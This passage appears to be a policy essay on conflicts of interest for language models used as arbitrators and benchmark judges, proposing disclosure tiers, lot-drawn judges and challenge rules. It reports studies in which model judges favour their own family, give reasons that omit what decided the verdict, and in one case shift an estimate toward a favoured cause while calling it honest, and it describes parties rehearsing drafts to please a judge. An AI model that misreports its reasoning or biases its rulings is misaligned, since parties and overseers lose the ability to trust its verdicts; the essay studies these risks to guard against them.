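The developer's sales to parties would lead to many disclosures unless somebody defined "significant". One possible threshold is 1% of the developer's annual revenue, which is arbitrary but would keep ordinary subscriptions out of the Waivable Red tier.

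Human arbitrators disclose repeat appointments because they may want the next one. When the judge is a model, the reason for disclosure is that the party learns from each case how the model decides and can keep naming it while the results are good. The Kleros team's article for Wolters Kluwer describes this incentive. A threshold of two appointments in three years means little when one standard contract sends thousands of disputes to the same model. Disclosing the number of cases and the share each side won would be more informative.

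If two panel members come from the same developer, that should be disclosed, for the simpler reason that disclosure takes almost no effort. Coming from different developers is poor evidence that models are independent, as Kohli's results on shared errors showed. General legal training belongs on the Green List because every useful legal judge has it, and an objection to it would apply equally to any replacement.

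### Private rehearsal

A mock trial is a practice hearing in which lawyers present their case to someone playing the arbitrator to find out which arguments work. The IBA added this work to the Orange List in 2024. Arbitrators must disclose it if one party has hired them for it at least twice in the past three years in unrelated matters, or if the same lawyers have done so more than three times.

Rehearsing the actual dispute before the person who will decide it would be much more serious, because that counts as prior involvement. Even a preliminary call to a prospective arbitrator stays on the Green List only if it doesn't go into the merits beyond a basic description of the case.

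A human arbitrator risks growing close to the party or making up their mind early. A model that starts each session afresh does neither, but the party can practise on the same model that decides the case, which no mock trial could offer. The party can submit the real documents hundreds of times, change one paragraph at a time and keep whatever wins most often.

How much this helps depends on how sensitive the verdict is to drafting. Suppose a case is evenly balanced, and that across competent drafts of one side's submission the chance of winning varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the expected chance for the best of $n$ drafts is

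$$50 + 5m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten drafts and 2.51 for a hundred, so the party's chance would rise to about 58% or 63%. The 5 points are an assumption, and the party would also have to measure each draft's chance accurately. At 400 runs per draft, the standard error would be 2.5 points and a hundred drafts would take 40,000 runs. That might be worthwhile for a company with thousands of similar disputes, but hardly for a customer with one.

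Experiments on other kinds of writing suggest that the gains are real. *LLM-REVal* (2025) had research papers revised in response to a model's reviews and then reviewed again. Average scores rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers written by models and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 written by people. Some of that rise may be luck, because all the papers had failed the first round, and papers that scored low by chance would tend to score higher on a second reading even without changes.

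In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), repeated revision also substantially raised a model judge's scores for patent drafts. General revision soon stopped helping, but revision guided by quality feedback kept raising the scores through the last round tested. After enough rounds, drafts written with little reasoning scored nearly as high as much more expensive ones.

A higher score may mean a better document. If a reviewer points out a missing step in an argument and the author adds it, a judge ought to reward the correction. But rehearsal would also reveal preferences that have little to do with merit. In the medical experiment, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. Longer answers may have been more complete, but a party that saw its chances rise with length would have no reason to find out whether that was the reason.

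Someone outside the loop would have to compare the drafts to tell improvement from gaming. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes a suitable starting point, a ten-round loop in which one model reviews a paper, another edits it, and a third rejects edits that aren't permitted. For arbitration, researchers could take closed cases, put one side's submission through such a loop, and show the first and last drafts to experienced arbitrators and to a different model. If only the judge used in the loop preferred the last draft, the party would have learned to please that judge without improving its case.

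Parties can already pay to rehearse a case with the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced it as a way for parties to develop their legal or negotiation strategy. One party uploads the materials for both sides and, according to the association's *Resolution Simulator* page, can test strategies before, during or outside a binding arbitration. The law firm Dechert suggests that interested practitioners consider using a simulator to test the AI Arbitrator's capabilities.

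The permission to use it during a case matters most, because a party that has its opponent's submission can test its replies against the actual arguments. Before a case starts, the party has to guess what those arguments will be.

In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association stresses that the simulator is a separate tool and that a human signs every award. This makes rehearsal less valuable, since an argument that works on the system won't necessarily win, but rehearsal is still useful as long as the arbitrator starts from the system's draft.

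There is also a good case for allowing rehearsal. Mock trials with experienced arbitrators are expensive, while a small business can afford to try its argument on a model a few times. If both sides rehearse equally well, their advantages should roughly cancel.

Treating every rehearsal as prior involvement would also let a party disqualify any model judge it disliked by rehearsing before it. An arbitrator can turn down a mock trial, but a public model is open to anyone who pays. The table therefore puts rehearsal in the Orange tier when both sides can use the same version of the model with the same instructions. If only one side has that access, the other should have to agree expressly before the model can serve.

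Disclosure will not catch a party that lies about what it did on its own computer. A better protection is to choose the judge by lot after both sides have filed their final submissions. With five models in the draw, a party that rehearsed with one of them would have a one-in-five chance of getting it as the judge. Rehearsing would still help somewhat, because a draft that appeals to one model may well appeal to the others.

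### A benchmark judged by a contestant's sibling

Suppose a publisher tests four writing assistants, A to D, each from a different developer. Its only judge, a larger model from A's family, compares every pair. A wins 56% of its comparisons, B 51%, C 47% and D 46%, and the publisher wants to announce that A is best.

The judge isn't scoring its own answers, so the closest tie is that its developer has a candidate in the comparison. To see whether this could have decided the result, let $L$ be the extra support that a judge gives its own family compared with judges from the other three families. If the publisher replaced the sibling with a balanced panel of one judge from each family, A would lose $\frac{3}{4}L$, because the sibling would still have a quarter of the vote. The four win rates must still add up to 200%, so the other candidates would gain an average of $\frac{1}{4}L$ each. The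 expected change in A's lead over an average rival is therefore

$$\text{new lead} = \text{old lead} - L$$

Awuni and colleagues found an average $L$ of 6.7 points. With that value, A would fall to about 51.0% and B would rise to about 52.7%, so B would win. With 3.4 points, the smallest value they found for any family, A would keep a lead of 1.6 points. The publisher doesn't know which value applies to its judge, so it can't tell whether A or B won.

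A lead of 5 points is not unusually small, either. Awuni and colleagues found that their average was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard. The median gap was 1.09 points.

In the proposed tiers, the sibling could serve only with the express consent of all four developers and a check by an unconnected judge. *Poli-Bias* shows that such a check is practical. It rescored all its response pairs with a second judge, GLM-4.7, and reports consistent model rankings from both judges. Here the publisher should do the same with a model from a fifth developer. If A still leads clearly, the publisher can announce the win. If B comes out ahead, the fair result is a tie, since the fifth developer's judge may have its own biases.

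### A dispute between a cloud company and its customer

Suppose a retailer refuses to pay a cloud company's $180,000 bill after an outage. The cloud company's standard contract names a language model to judge such disputes. The cloud company owns 15% of the model's developer and rents it most of its computing power. The retailer also pays the developer $2,000 a month for an office assistant. The cloud company has used the model in 400 earlier disputes and won 92% of them. It has also rehearsed this dispute using instructions the retailer has never seen.

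The 15% stake would not normally give the cloud company control of the developer, so the two don't count as the same party. A controlling stake would put the model in the Non-Waivable Red tier. The computing contract is still a significant commercial relationship, which makes the tie Waivable Red. The rehearsal on unequal terms also falls in that tier. The retailer's subscription is far too small to be significant, so it belongs in the Orange tier.

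The 400 earlier cases also belong there. A 92% win rate doesn't prove bias, because customers who refuse to pay may usually be in the wrong. Running a sample of the same files through another model, as the Kleros team did with the Lemon complaints, would help show how much the choice of model contributed to that rate.

A party can accept a model with a serious conflict only by informed and express consent. The cloud company might argue that the retailer consented by signing the contract, but the retailer knew nothing of the stake, the computing contract or the rehearsal when it signed. It could still accept the model now, but in this example it refuses.

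The parties then exclude that developer and agree on three models from other developers. After filing their final submissions, they draw one of the three by lot. The chosen model's developer sells ordinary subscriptions to both sides. Both disclose this and neither objects, so the model decides the case. It may well find for the cloud company, but the retailer will have much less reason to blame the choice of judge.

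If the cloud company had built the model itself, entry 1.1 would exclude the model and this careful sorting would be unnecessary. Finke and Casper print an answer that suggests why a customer might want that exclusion. When asked what to do about a report that a customer had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, Claude Opus 4.7 advised keeping the subscription and called the delay "a service quality issue, not a trust-breaking one". Finke and Casper chose this answer as an extreme example, so it isn't typical. The advice may have been sensible, but a customer with a billing dispute would be unlikely to want the model that gave it as a judge.

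### Where a model differs from an arbitrator

Many entries on the IBA's lists concern money or future work, and a model has neither an income nor a career. This justifies dropping some entries, such as friendship with a party's lawyer, which has no clear equivalent, but not the rest, because the test of justifiable doubts concerns influence rather than motive. Model judges in several experiments favoured their own text without gaining anything by it. In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The financial entries still make sense if they apply to the developer, which does have an income.

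General Standard 2(a) is harder to adapt because it requires arbitrators to step down if they doubt their own impartiality, and a model's statements about its own impartiality can be badly wrong. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of black spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that the estimate would settle a bet, with money going to a good cause if it fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. They then swapped the two causes. A model that ignored the bet should land on the good side about half the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time.

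In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, then revised its figure to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the answer as honest. A rule that relied on this model to withdraw when in doubt would have left it in place. Gemini and Qwen models more often reported that they were aiming for the good cause, so models can sometimes report a bias, but a deployer can't rely on them to do so.

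Puig and Strezhnev's experiments on arbitrators showed that human self-knowledge is not much of a safeguard either. For models, the deployer can take over the duty by testing the judge with the parties' names and roles reversed, and withdrawing it if the verdicts change too often. Telling the judge to be fair is less dependable. When Betley and colleagues tried this with coding agents grading labelled answers, it removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

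Finke and Casper point out that people's biases vary, whereas an AI's are copied identically across hundreds of millions of instances. A biased model can therefore skew every case in an industry the same way, far more cases than one biased arbitrator would have time to hear.

Copying has advantages too. A test on one copy is good evidence about all the others that run the same version with the same instructions. Testing one arbitrator never reveals as much about another. The worry in *Halliburton* about information passing from one case to another also mostly disappears if the deployer keeps no memory between cases.

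### When every strong judge has a tie

Strict tiers may leave no model eligible to judge, which is the most practical objection to them. The tiers would rule out each of the four families in the medical experiment as sole judge of a public ranking of those families, and those are the models most deployers would want.

The IBA's footnote on specialised fields is of limited help because it covers only repeat appointments. By analogy, the shortage of strong models could justify using the same judge in many cases, but it could not justify letting that judge score its own developer's products unchecked.

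The pool is also larger than four. When choosing companies for their study, Finke and Casper found 17 that had been among the nine most-used providers in at least one week of the previous year on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Some of these companies' models may be weaker or may build on another developer's, so a judge with an unconnected brand name may still have a connection. A weaker judge may also be unable to separate two excellent candidates, in which case it is more honest to report a tie than to use a biased expert's ranking.

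Each judge could instead sit out only when its own family's candidate comes up, as *DLawBench* does. This can be unfair in a new way if some judges are stricter than others. Suppose one of three judges scores everything 0.6 points lower than the other two. Because that judge doesn't score its own family's candidate, the candidate gains 0.2 points on average over equally good rivals. The deployer can avoid this by adjusting for each judge's strictness before combining the scores.

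The rules could also let a deployer show that a particular tie is harmless. The tie could move from Waivable Red to Orange if, on a large enough sample of the same task, the judge treats its own family no more favourably than unconnected judges do. The studies that found no family preference suggest that some judges would pass. The deployer would have to repeat the test after each version update. A small sample shouldn't count, because it could miss a bias large enough to change the winner.

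Some laws deal with unavoidable conflicts of interest by regulating the result instead of removing the decision-maker. Finke and Casper cite the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. A company that runs a search engine can't recuse itself from ranking the results, and a developer that publishes a leaderboard scored by its own judge model is in a similar position.

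The shortage is much less severe in ordinary disputes. Most involve only two parties, neither of which builds language models, so several developers will usually have no significant tie to either party. Disputes between AI companies are the exception, but a human arbitrator can still hear them.

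## What would have to be disclosed, and by whom

Sorting ties into tiers helps only if somebody discloses them. Human arbitrators do much of the disclosing themselves, since General Standards 3 and 7 require them to look for their own ties and report them. A model judge can't take on that duty, because it may have no information about who owns its developer or which text it was trained on, and experiments show that its written reasons often omit what changed its verdict.

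### What a judge's reasons leave out

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. Each judge picked the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached a made-up label to each text, for example one that attributed it to a person or a language model, or dated it to 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

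The texts stayed the same, so a judge that ignored the labels would have chosen the same text both times. The table gives the results for creative writing. Each shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first text when that text had the favoured label and when it had the other label.

| Judge | Shift towards the newer date | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards the human author | Reasons that mention the author |
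|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% |

A candid judge would mention the label only in the comparisons it decided. Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points means the date decided at least 71 of the 100 comparisons, but none of the reasons it gave mentioned the date.

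On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, and the date still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. The other four judges never mentioned it. Using the date is partly defensible for factual questions, where a recent answer may well be more accurate, but it is much harder to defend for a story.

A mention doesn't show that a label mattered, either. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, Qwen mentioned it in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but swapping the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Changing the date moved GPT-4o's choices on the same questions by 30 points, though it never mentioned the date. Someone who read only the written reasons would have worried about the effect of ethnicity on Qwen and missed the effect of dates on GPT-4o.

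The experiment doesn't show what a judge would report if asked directly about its biases. The prompt only required the judge to explain why the chosen text was better, and the format put the choice before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice.

All six models are now old, and the results of newer tests are mixed. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open models as judges on pairs of summaries that a single model had written to convey the same content. They labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. The judges gave verdicts with false labels, then saw the true ones and changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when a judge first had to write down its evidence, with quotations, and then score from those notes alone.

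Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some judges may have treated the correction as a hint that their first answer was wrong. They also report that judges heavily reworded their explanations even when the verdict stayed the same, but the figures are hard to believe. On their scale, two unrelated texts would score 0.5, but explanations of the same verdict scored 0.75 to 0.81.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for factors that influenced more recent models' decisions on job, loan and university applications but didn't appear in their reasoning. In hiring, these factors shifted decisions by 3% to 5%, compared with 6% to 12% in earlier work, perhaps because reasoning reduces bias. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the most about demographic factors, but its reasoning still left out some effects of race. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), however, cites evidence that stronger reasoning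 models show larger judging biases, so a deployer can't assume that buying a better model will fix these biases.

### Who knows what

The developer knows most of what a party would want to know, including the model's training data and standing instructions, and who the developer's own shareholders and large customers are.

It can also examine the model's internal activity. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) did this with open models on LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, but a small program that read the same judges' internal activity reached 84.6%. It still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of surface features such as length and position. A developer, or anyone with an open model, can therefore learn things about a judge that its verdicts don't reveal. The program had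 learned from human labels, though, so the result doesn't mean that the judges were hiding the right answer.

The deployer knows the instructions, the rubric and the settings, and it chooses any worked examples in the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the mix of "yes" and "no" examples can bias a judge's verdicts, and that this bias inflates scores. A deployer that wanted a product to pass could therefore improve its chances with a set of examples that looks innocent.

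The arbitral institution can count how often each company has used a model and how often that company won. A customer with a single complaint has no other way to get those figures. An institution that sells its own AI service, like the American Arbitration Association, has an interest in how the figures look, so someone outside the institution should be able to check them.

The party that chose the model knows about its own dealings with the developer and whether it has rehearsed the case.

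The candidate's developer is the best source for disclosures about preference leakage because it knows whose outputs it trained on, which the judge's developer may not. But leading developers' terms of use commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a truthful disclosure could mean admitting a breach of contract.

Each signatory should attest only to what it can know. It should be allowed to answer "unknown" if it explains how it looked for the information, because a form that allows only yes or no would encourage guessing.

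### A sample statement

Suppose that, in the dispute between the cloud company and the retailer over a $180,000 bill, an arbitral institution runs the model named in the contract, so the institution is also the deployer. The retailer should receive a one-page statement something like the following before it decides whether to accept the model. The additional details are invented.

| Item | Entry | Signed by |
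|---|---|---|
| Version | Model Q, version 4.1, released 3 August 2026 and fixed for this case on 2 November | Developer and institution |
| Instructions | Full prompt, rubric and three worked examples in Annex A. Developer's standing instructions in Annex B. No memory between cases | Institution and developer |
| Owners and business ties | The cloud company owns 15% of the developer and rents it most of its computing power. The retailer pays the developer $2,000 a month for an office assistant | Developer and both parties |
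| Post-training data | Licensed legal texts, ratings by contractors and answers from version 3. No documents from either party | Developer |
| Use of its outputs to train other models | The assistant that drafted the cloud company's submissions learned from complete answers by Model Q | Cloud company |
| Family preference | Supports text from its own family 4.0 points more than an unconnected judge does. The 95% interval is 0.5 to 7.5, from 1,600 pairs of legal submissions | Institution |
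| Past selection | 400 disputes involving the cloud company, which won 92% | Institution |
| Rehearsal | The cloud company rehearsed this dispute 60 times with the Annex A instructions, before the retailer had them | Cloud company |
| Changes | The developer will give 30 days' notice before changing or withdrawing version 4.1. All signatories will report other changes within three days | All |

Of the entries, the retailer would be least likely to discover the one about the drafting assistant for itself. The assistant might carry a different brand, and neither the model's name nor a list of shareholders would show the connection.

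The interval for family preference matters as much as the figure. Suppose the connected judge and an unconnected judge each pick a winner in $n$ pairs, with support close to 50%. If their verdicts are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.25}{n}} \approx \frac{1.39}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The margin of error is 3.5 points with 1,600 pairs and 6.9 points with 400. The second figure is slightly larger than the average family preference of 6.7 points in the four-family experiment, so a deployer could run a small test on a judge with a typical bias and truthfully report no significant effect. The margin shrinks if the two judges agree on many pairs, but the statement should still give the interval and the number of pairs.

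The form includes notice of changes because an update can shift verdicts towards one party, as one seems to have done in the Lemon test. It has no space for the model's own assessment of its impartiality because the assessment would add little.

### What existing rules already require

Arbitrators' broad powers over procedure extend to the parties' use of AI. But according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' new Guideline on the Use of AI* (2025), no specific rules governed AI when the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) published its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025). The guideline applies alongside the law and doesn't override it.

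Ciarb's templates require parties to identify the AI tools they intend to use, including the version, and require the tribunal to disclose its own use of AI in advance. The duty to disclose normally continues throughout the case. If someone alleges that a tool is biased, Ciarb encourages arbitrators to consider the training data, where available, and suggests they may ask for any bias audits.

All this assumes that a human arbitrator decides the case with some help from software. Ciarb advises arbitrators not to delegate tasks such as legal analysis to AI if that could influence their decisions, so having a model draft a whole award goes well beyond the use it envisages. The guideline has no item on who owns a tool's developer or what business the developer does with a party. It also largely doesn't regulate the parties' private use of AI, as long as this doesn't interfere with the proceedings,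 so probably nobody would have to disclose rehearsing a case with AI.

The guideline is inconsistent about objections. Under the main text, arbitrators should not use a tool if the parties disagree about it. Under the longer template order, the tribunal can use the tool despite an objection if it explains how it will reduce the risks. It must first allow 14 days for written comments and hold a hearing if either side wants one. A party facing a model that its opponent chose would much prefer the main text's rule.

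The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines on AI suggest that disclosure, where appropriate, might include the tool's settings and the complete prompt with its output.

The European Union's AI Act (2024), which is binding law, treats AI as high-risk when courts use it to help interpret facts and law or apply law to facts. The same goes for similar uses in alternative dispute resolution whose results have legal effects for the parties. The system's supplier must give deployers information about its accuracy and limitations, and deployers must tell individuals that the system is helping to make decisions about them. If the Act applied, the deployer would have to tell the Lemon customer with the disputed $60 charge, but not the retailer, which is a company.

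The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for this type of system until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on them should check which date applies. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted in 2025 that the UK has no comparable general AI statute.

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's template covers large datasets, scraped websites and synthetic data, including which commercially available models generated the synthetic data. A summary could reveal a direct case of preference leakage. It could also reveal an indirect case if every developer in the chain had published a summary and a reader traced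 each model back to its teacher.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers don't have to name the model that produced the synthetic data, which someone looking for preference leakage would need to know. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

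Some researchers already publish more than any of these rules require. Kim and colleagues (2024) released the weights and training data of Prometheus 2, a model built to judge other models' answers. They report that they started from Mistral's models and trained on feedback written by GPT-4. A deployer can therefore see that the judge has ties to Mistral and OpenAI, but would still have to test whether those ties bias its verdicts.

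| Item | Closest existing source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Ciarb's templates | Bind only those who adopt them |
| Instructions | Silicon Valley guidelines | The developer's standing instructions |
| Owners and business ties | IBA Guidelines, for human arbitrators | Any equivalent for a model's developer |
| Post-training data | EU summary and California's law | Who rated the answers, and by what standard |
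| Use of outputs to train other models | EU summary | Older models until August 2027, and unpublished links in the chain |
| Family preference | Ciarb's suggestion to ask for bias audits | An agreed test, a minimum sample and an interval |
| Past selection | IBA's Orange List, for human arbitrators | Any body that must count a model's cases |
| Rehearsal | IBA's entry on mock trials | Practice on the model itself |
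| Version changes | Ciarb's continuing duty to disclose | Advance notice from the developer |

None of these rules requires the publisher of a benchmark to disclose anything about its judge. Ownership ties would be the easiest to add to the rules, because developers and parties already know them and disclosing them reveals nothing about how to build a model.

### When the developer will not disclose

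In arbitration, anyone who can't disclose a tie must decline the appointment. Applying this rule strictly to model judges would exclude most of the strongest commercial models, because their developers don't publish their post-training data.

There is a decent argument for being that strict. An arbitrator's secret usually belongs to a client, whereas here it belongs to the developer, which gains when people choose its model. It isn't obvious why a company should be able to keep its secret and still have its model chosen. But exclusion also hurts the parties, who may end up with a worse judge, and most of the secret has nothing to do with impartiality. A developer could confirm that it had trained on a party's documents without describing the rest of its data, much like the limited disclosure Lady Arden suggested in *Halliburton*.

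The other side would still have to trust that answer. One way to support it is to let an outsider inspect the records in confidence and report the conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, recently did this on a much larger question. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

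Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on them. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

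These terms left room for disagreement. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR (2026) had also read the unredacted version of an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in its public review.

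Outsiders still had to take much on trust. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason not to share the assessment with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

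In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects more broadly that an auditor has few clear claims to verify, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. If the evidence stays secret, everyone else has to rely on judgments they can't examine, and the methods are unlikely to improve.

This objection applies less to much of the sample statement. Whether a developer trained on a party's documents is a factual question, and two competent reviewers with the same records should usually reach the same answer. Much of the redacted evidence in the Anthropic assessment had several plausible interpretations, so readers lost more by not seeing it. Family preference is more like that evidence, because the result depends on which test is used. The deployer should therefore publish the test and the verdicts.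 These needn't reveal anything about how the developer trained the model, but the deployer would have to replace confidential submissions with similar public ones.

A review of a model judge would also need stricter terms than METR had. The developer could redact its datasets and methods, but not the answer to any question on the form. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate. The reviewer should also have no stake in either party to the dispute, and the institution rather than the developer should choose the reviewer.

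No one would pay for such a review in a dispute over a $60 charge, but one review could cover every case that the same version of the model decides. The review could still miss a preference, since a model can pick one up from training text that shows no sign of it. If a developer refuses even a confidential review, the arbitration rule should apply and its model shouldn't serve.

### Whether disclosure can make bias worse

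Disclosure doesn't always help the people it is supposed to protect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look suggested a figure for each jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. One group of estimators learned that their adviser gained from high estimates.

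The advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed to the estimators. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough. Disclosure raised their estimates by about a dollar and made them less accurate.

Later experiments suggest why. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found signs that advisers exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and that having warned people makes some advisers feel freer to give biased advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because ignoring it might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed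 the conflict or when people could decide in private.

The effect on advisers is fairly easy to avoid with a model judge, because the model doesn't need to see the disclosure. Deployers should keep it out of the prompt anyway, since merely labelling work as the judge's own raises its scores. But the developer's staff will know about the disclosure, and might make less effort to remove a preference they have already declared.

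The estimators also could not replace their adviser, whereas a party can refuse a model. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose one tended to avoid it. A deployer that must disclose a model's ties, knowing that a party can refuse it, has a similar reason to choose one with fewer.

It is harder to control how readers use a disclosure. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at a medical journal in which some peer reviewers saw disclosures of the authors' financial conflicts and others did not. Both groups gave the papers almost the same ratings. People given a page of facts about a model judge may be no better at adjusting for them.

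Attaching a consequence to each entry would be safer. An entry in the Waivable Red tier should stop the model from serving until the other side expressly agrees, so that nobody has to work out how far to discount its verdict. Readers of a public ranking are closer to the estimators with the jars, because they can't refuse the judge. A warning would do little for them, so the publisher should print a ranking by an unconnected judge beside the original.

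## How a party could challenge a model judge

Once a party knows about a judge's tie, it needs a way to get that judge replaced. Arbitral institutions have well-tested procedures for this, and most of their steps would work for a model with modest changes. The evidence would change more, because a party can test a model judge directly.

### An ordinary challenge

The 2020 rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) are fairly typical. A party has 14 days to challenge an arbitrator, counted from the day the tribunal is formed or the day the party learns of the grounds, whichever is later. The party sends written reasons to the tribunal, the other parties and the LCIA Court, which supervises cases but is not a court of law.

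If all the other parties agree to the challenge within 14 days, the LCIA Court removes the arbitrator without giving reasons. The arbitrator can also resign, which doesn't count as admitting anything. Otherwise the Court invites comments from the arbitrator and the other parties, asks for more documents if it needs them, and gives a written decision with reasons. It can order a party to pay for the challenge.

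After an arbitrator is removed, the LCIA Court decides whether to repeat the original nominating process or choose the replacement some other way. The new tribunal then decides how much of the earlier proceedings should stand, but it can't reopen an award the old tribunal has already made.

Challenges to arbitrators rarely succeed. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2026) received 38 challenges in 2025 and accepted two. The London Court of International Arbitration upheld two of 39 between 2017 and 2022, according to CIS Arbitration Forum's *Judging the Judges* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *SIAC’s Compendium of Arbitrator Challenge Decisions* counts two successes among the 19 decisions that the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) has published. The Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre rejected all four challenges it received in 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's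 *HKIAC’s 2025 Statistics Highlight Record Caseload*. In total, six of these 100 challenges succeeded, though SIAC published only a selection of its decisions.

The low rate doesn't show that arbitrators are nearly always impartial. The ICC deals separately with objections that parties raise before an appointment, so the clearest conflicts may never become challenges. Another 35 ICC arbitrators resigned in 2025, and the ICC doesn't say how many of them had a conflict. Many challenges are also weak. Mondaq's *LCIA releases arbitration challenge decisions key insights* describes parties who present an appeal on the merits as a complaint about impartiality.

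Both successful SIAC challenges involved arbitrators who might have prejudged an issue. One was sitting in a related arbitration that had reached an advanced stage. The other had chaired an earlier tribunal that had expressed views on the same contract terms in a dispute between the same parties.

A strict version of this rule would disqualify almost any model judge that a company uses repeatedly. A model that has interpreted a standard clause for one customer will probably interpret it the same way for the next, even with no memory of the first case. A more workable rule would allow this objection only if the earlier case had the same parties, and would otherwise require that the new customer be given the earlier rulings. The customer could then argue against the model's usual reading, which the company already knows.

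### Who can object, and when

Either party should be able to challenge the model judge, including the party with ties to it, because some models judge their own side more harshly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

When the parties are candidates in a ranking, their developers would have to object for them. But developers that do well have no reason to complain, even though the ranking may mislead the people who rely on it. Those people, such as a hospital choosing a medical model, should also be able to challenge the judge. To keep out complaints from people who just dislike the ranking, the publisher could require every challenger to point to a disclosed relationship or a test result.

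The deadline is harder to adapt. Under Rule 27 of the SIAC (2025) rules, a party has 15 days to bring a challenge from when it knew of the grounds or reasonably should have known. The IBA's 30-day waiver rule works similarly. If a developer changes the model's version without telling anyone, a party has no reasonable way to know, so the period should start only when the party receives written notice.

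An institution can check for unannounced changes to a model by giving it the same closed cases every week. Some verdicts will change even if the model hasn't, so the institution should look for an unusual number of changed verdicts or a shift towards one side.

Faster procedures have shorter deadlines for challenges. A party has seven days in the ICC's new highly expedited procedure, according to Aceris Law, and three in SIAC's streamlined one. SIAC allows 24 hours for challenges to emergency arbitrators. Institutions may be tempted to shorten the deadline further for a model that decides a case in minutes, but testing a judge takes time, especially if people have to label the examples. One solution is to give the party 14 days to file a challenge and another 30 to provide test results. The developer would have to keep that version of the model available throughout.

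### Who decides

The developer shouldn't decide a challenge to its own model, because its reputation and sales depend on the outcome. The deployer is a poor choice too, since it picked the judge. In a dispute, the decision could go to a committee of people at the arbitral institution who had no part in selecting the model. Under a comparable LCIA rule, the institution's vice presidents can't take part in its handling of a case in which they sit as arbitrators.

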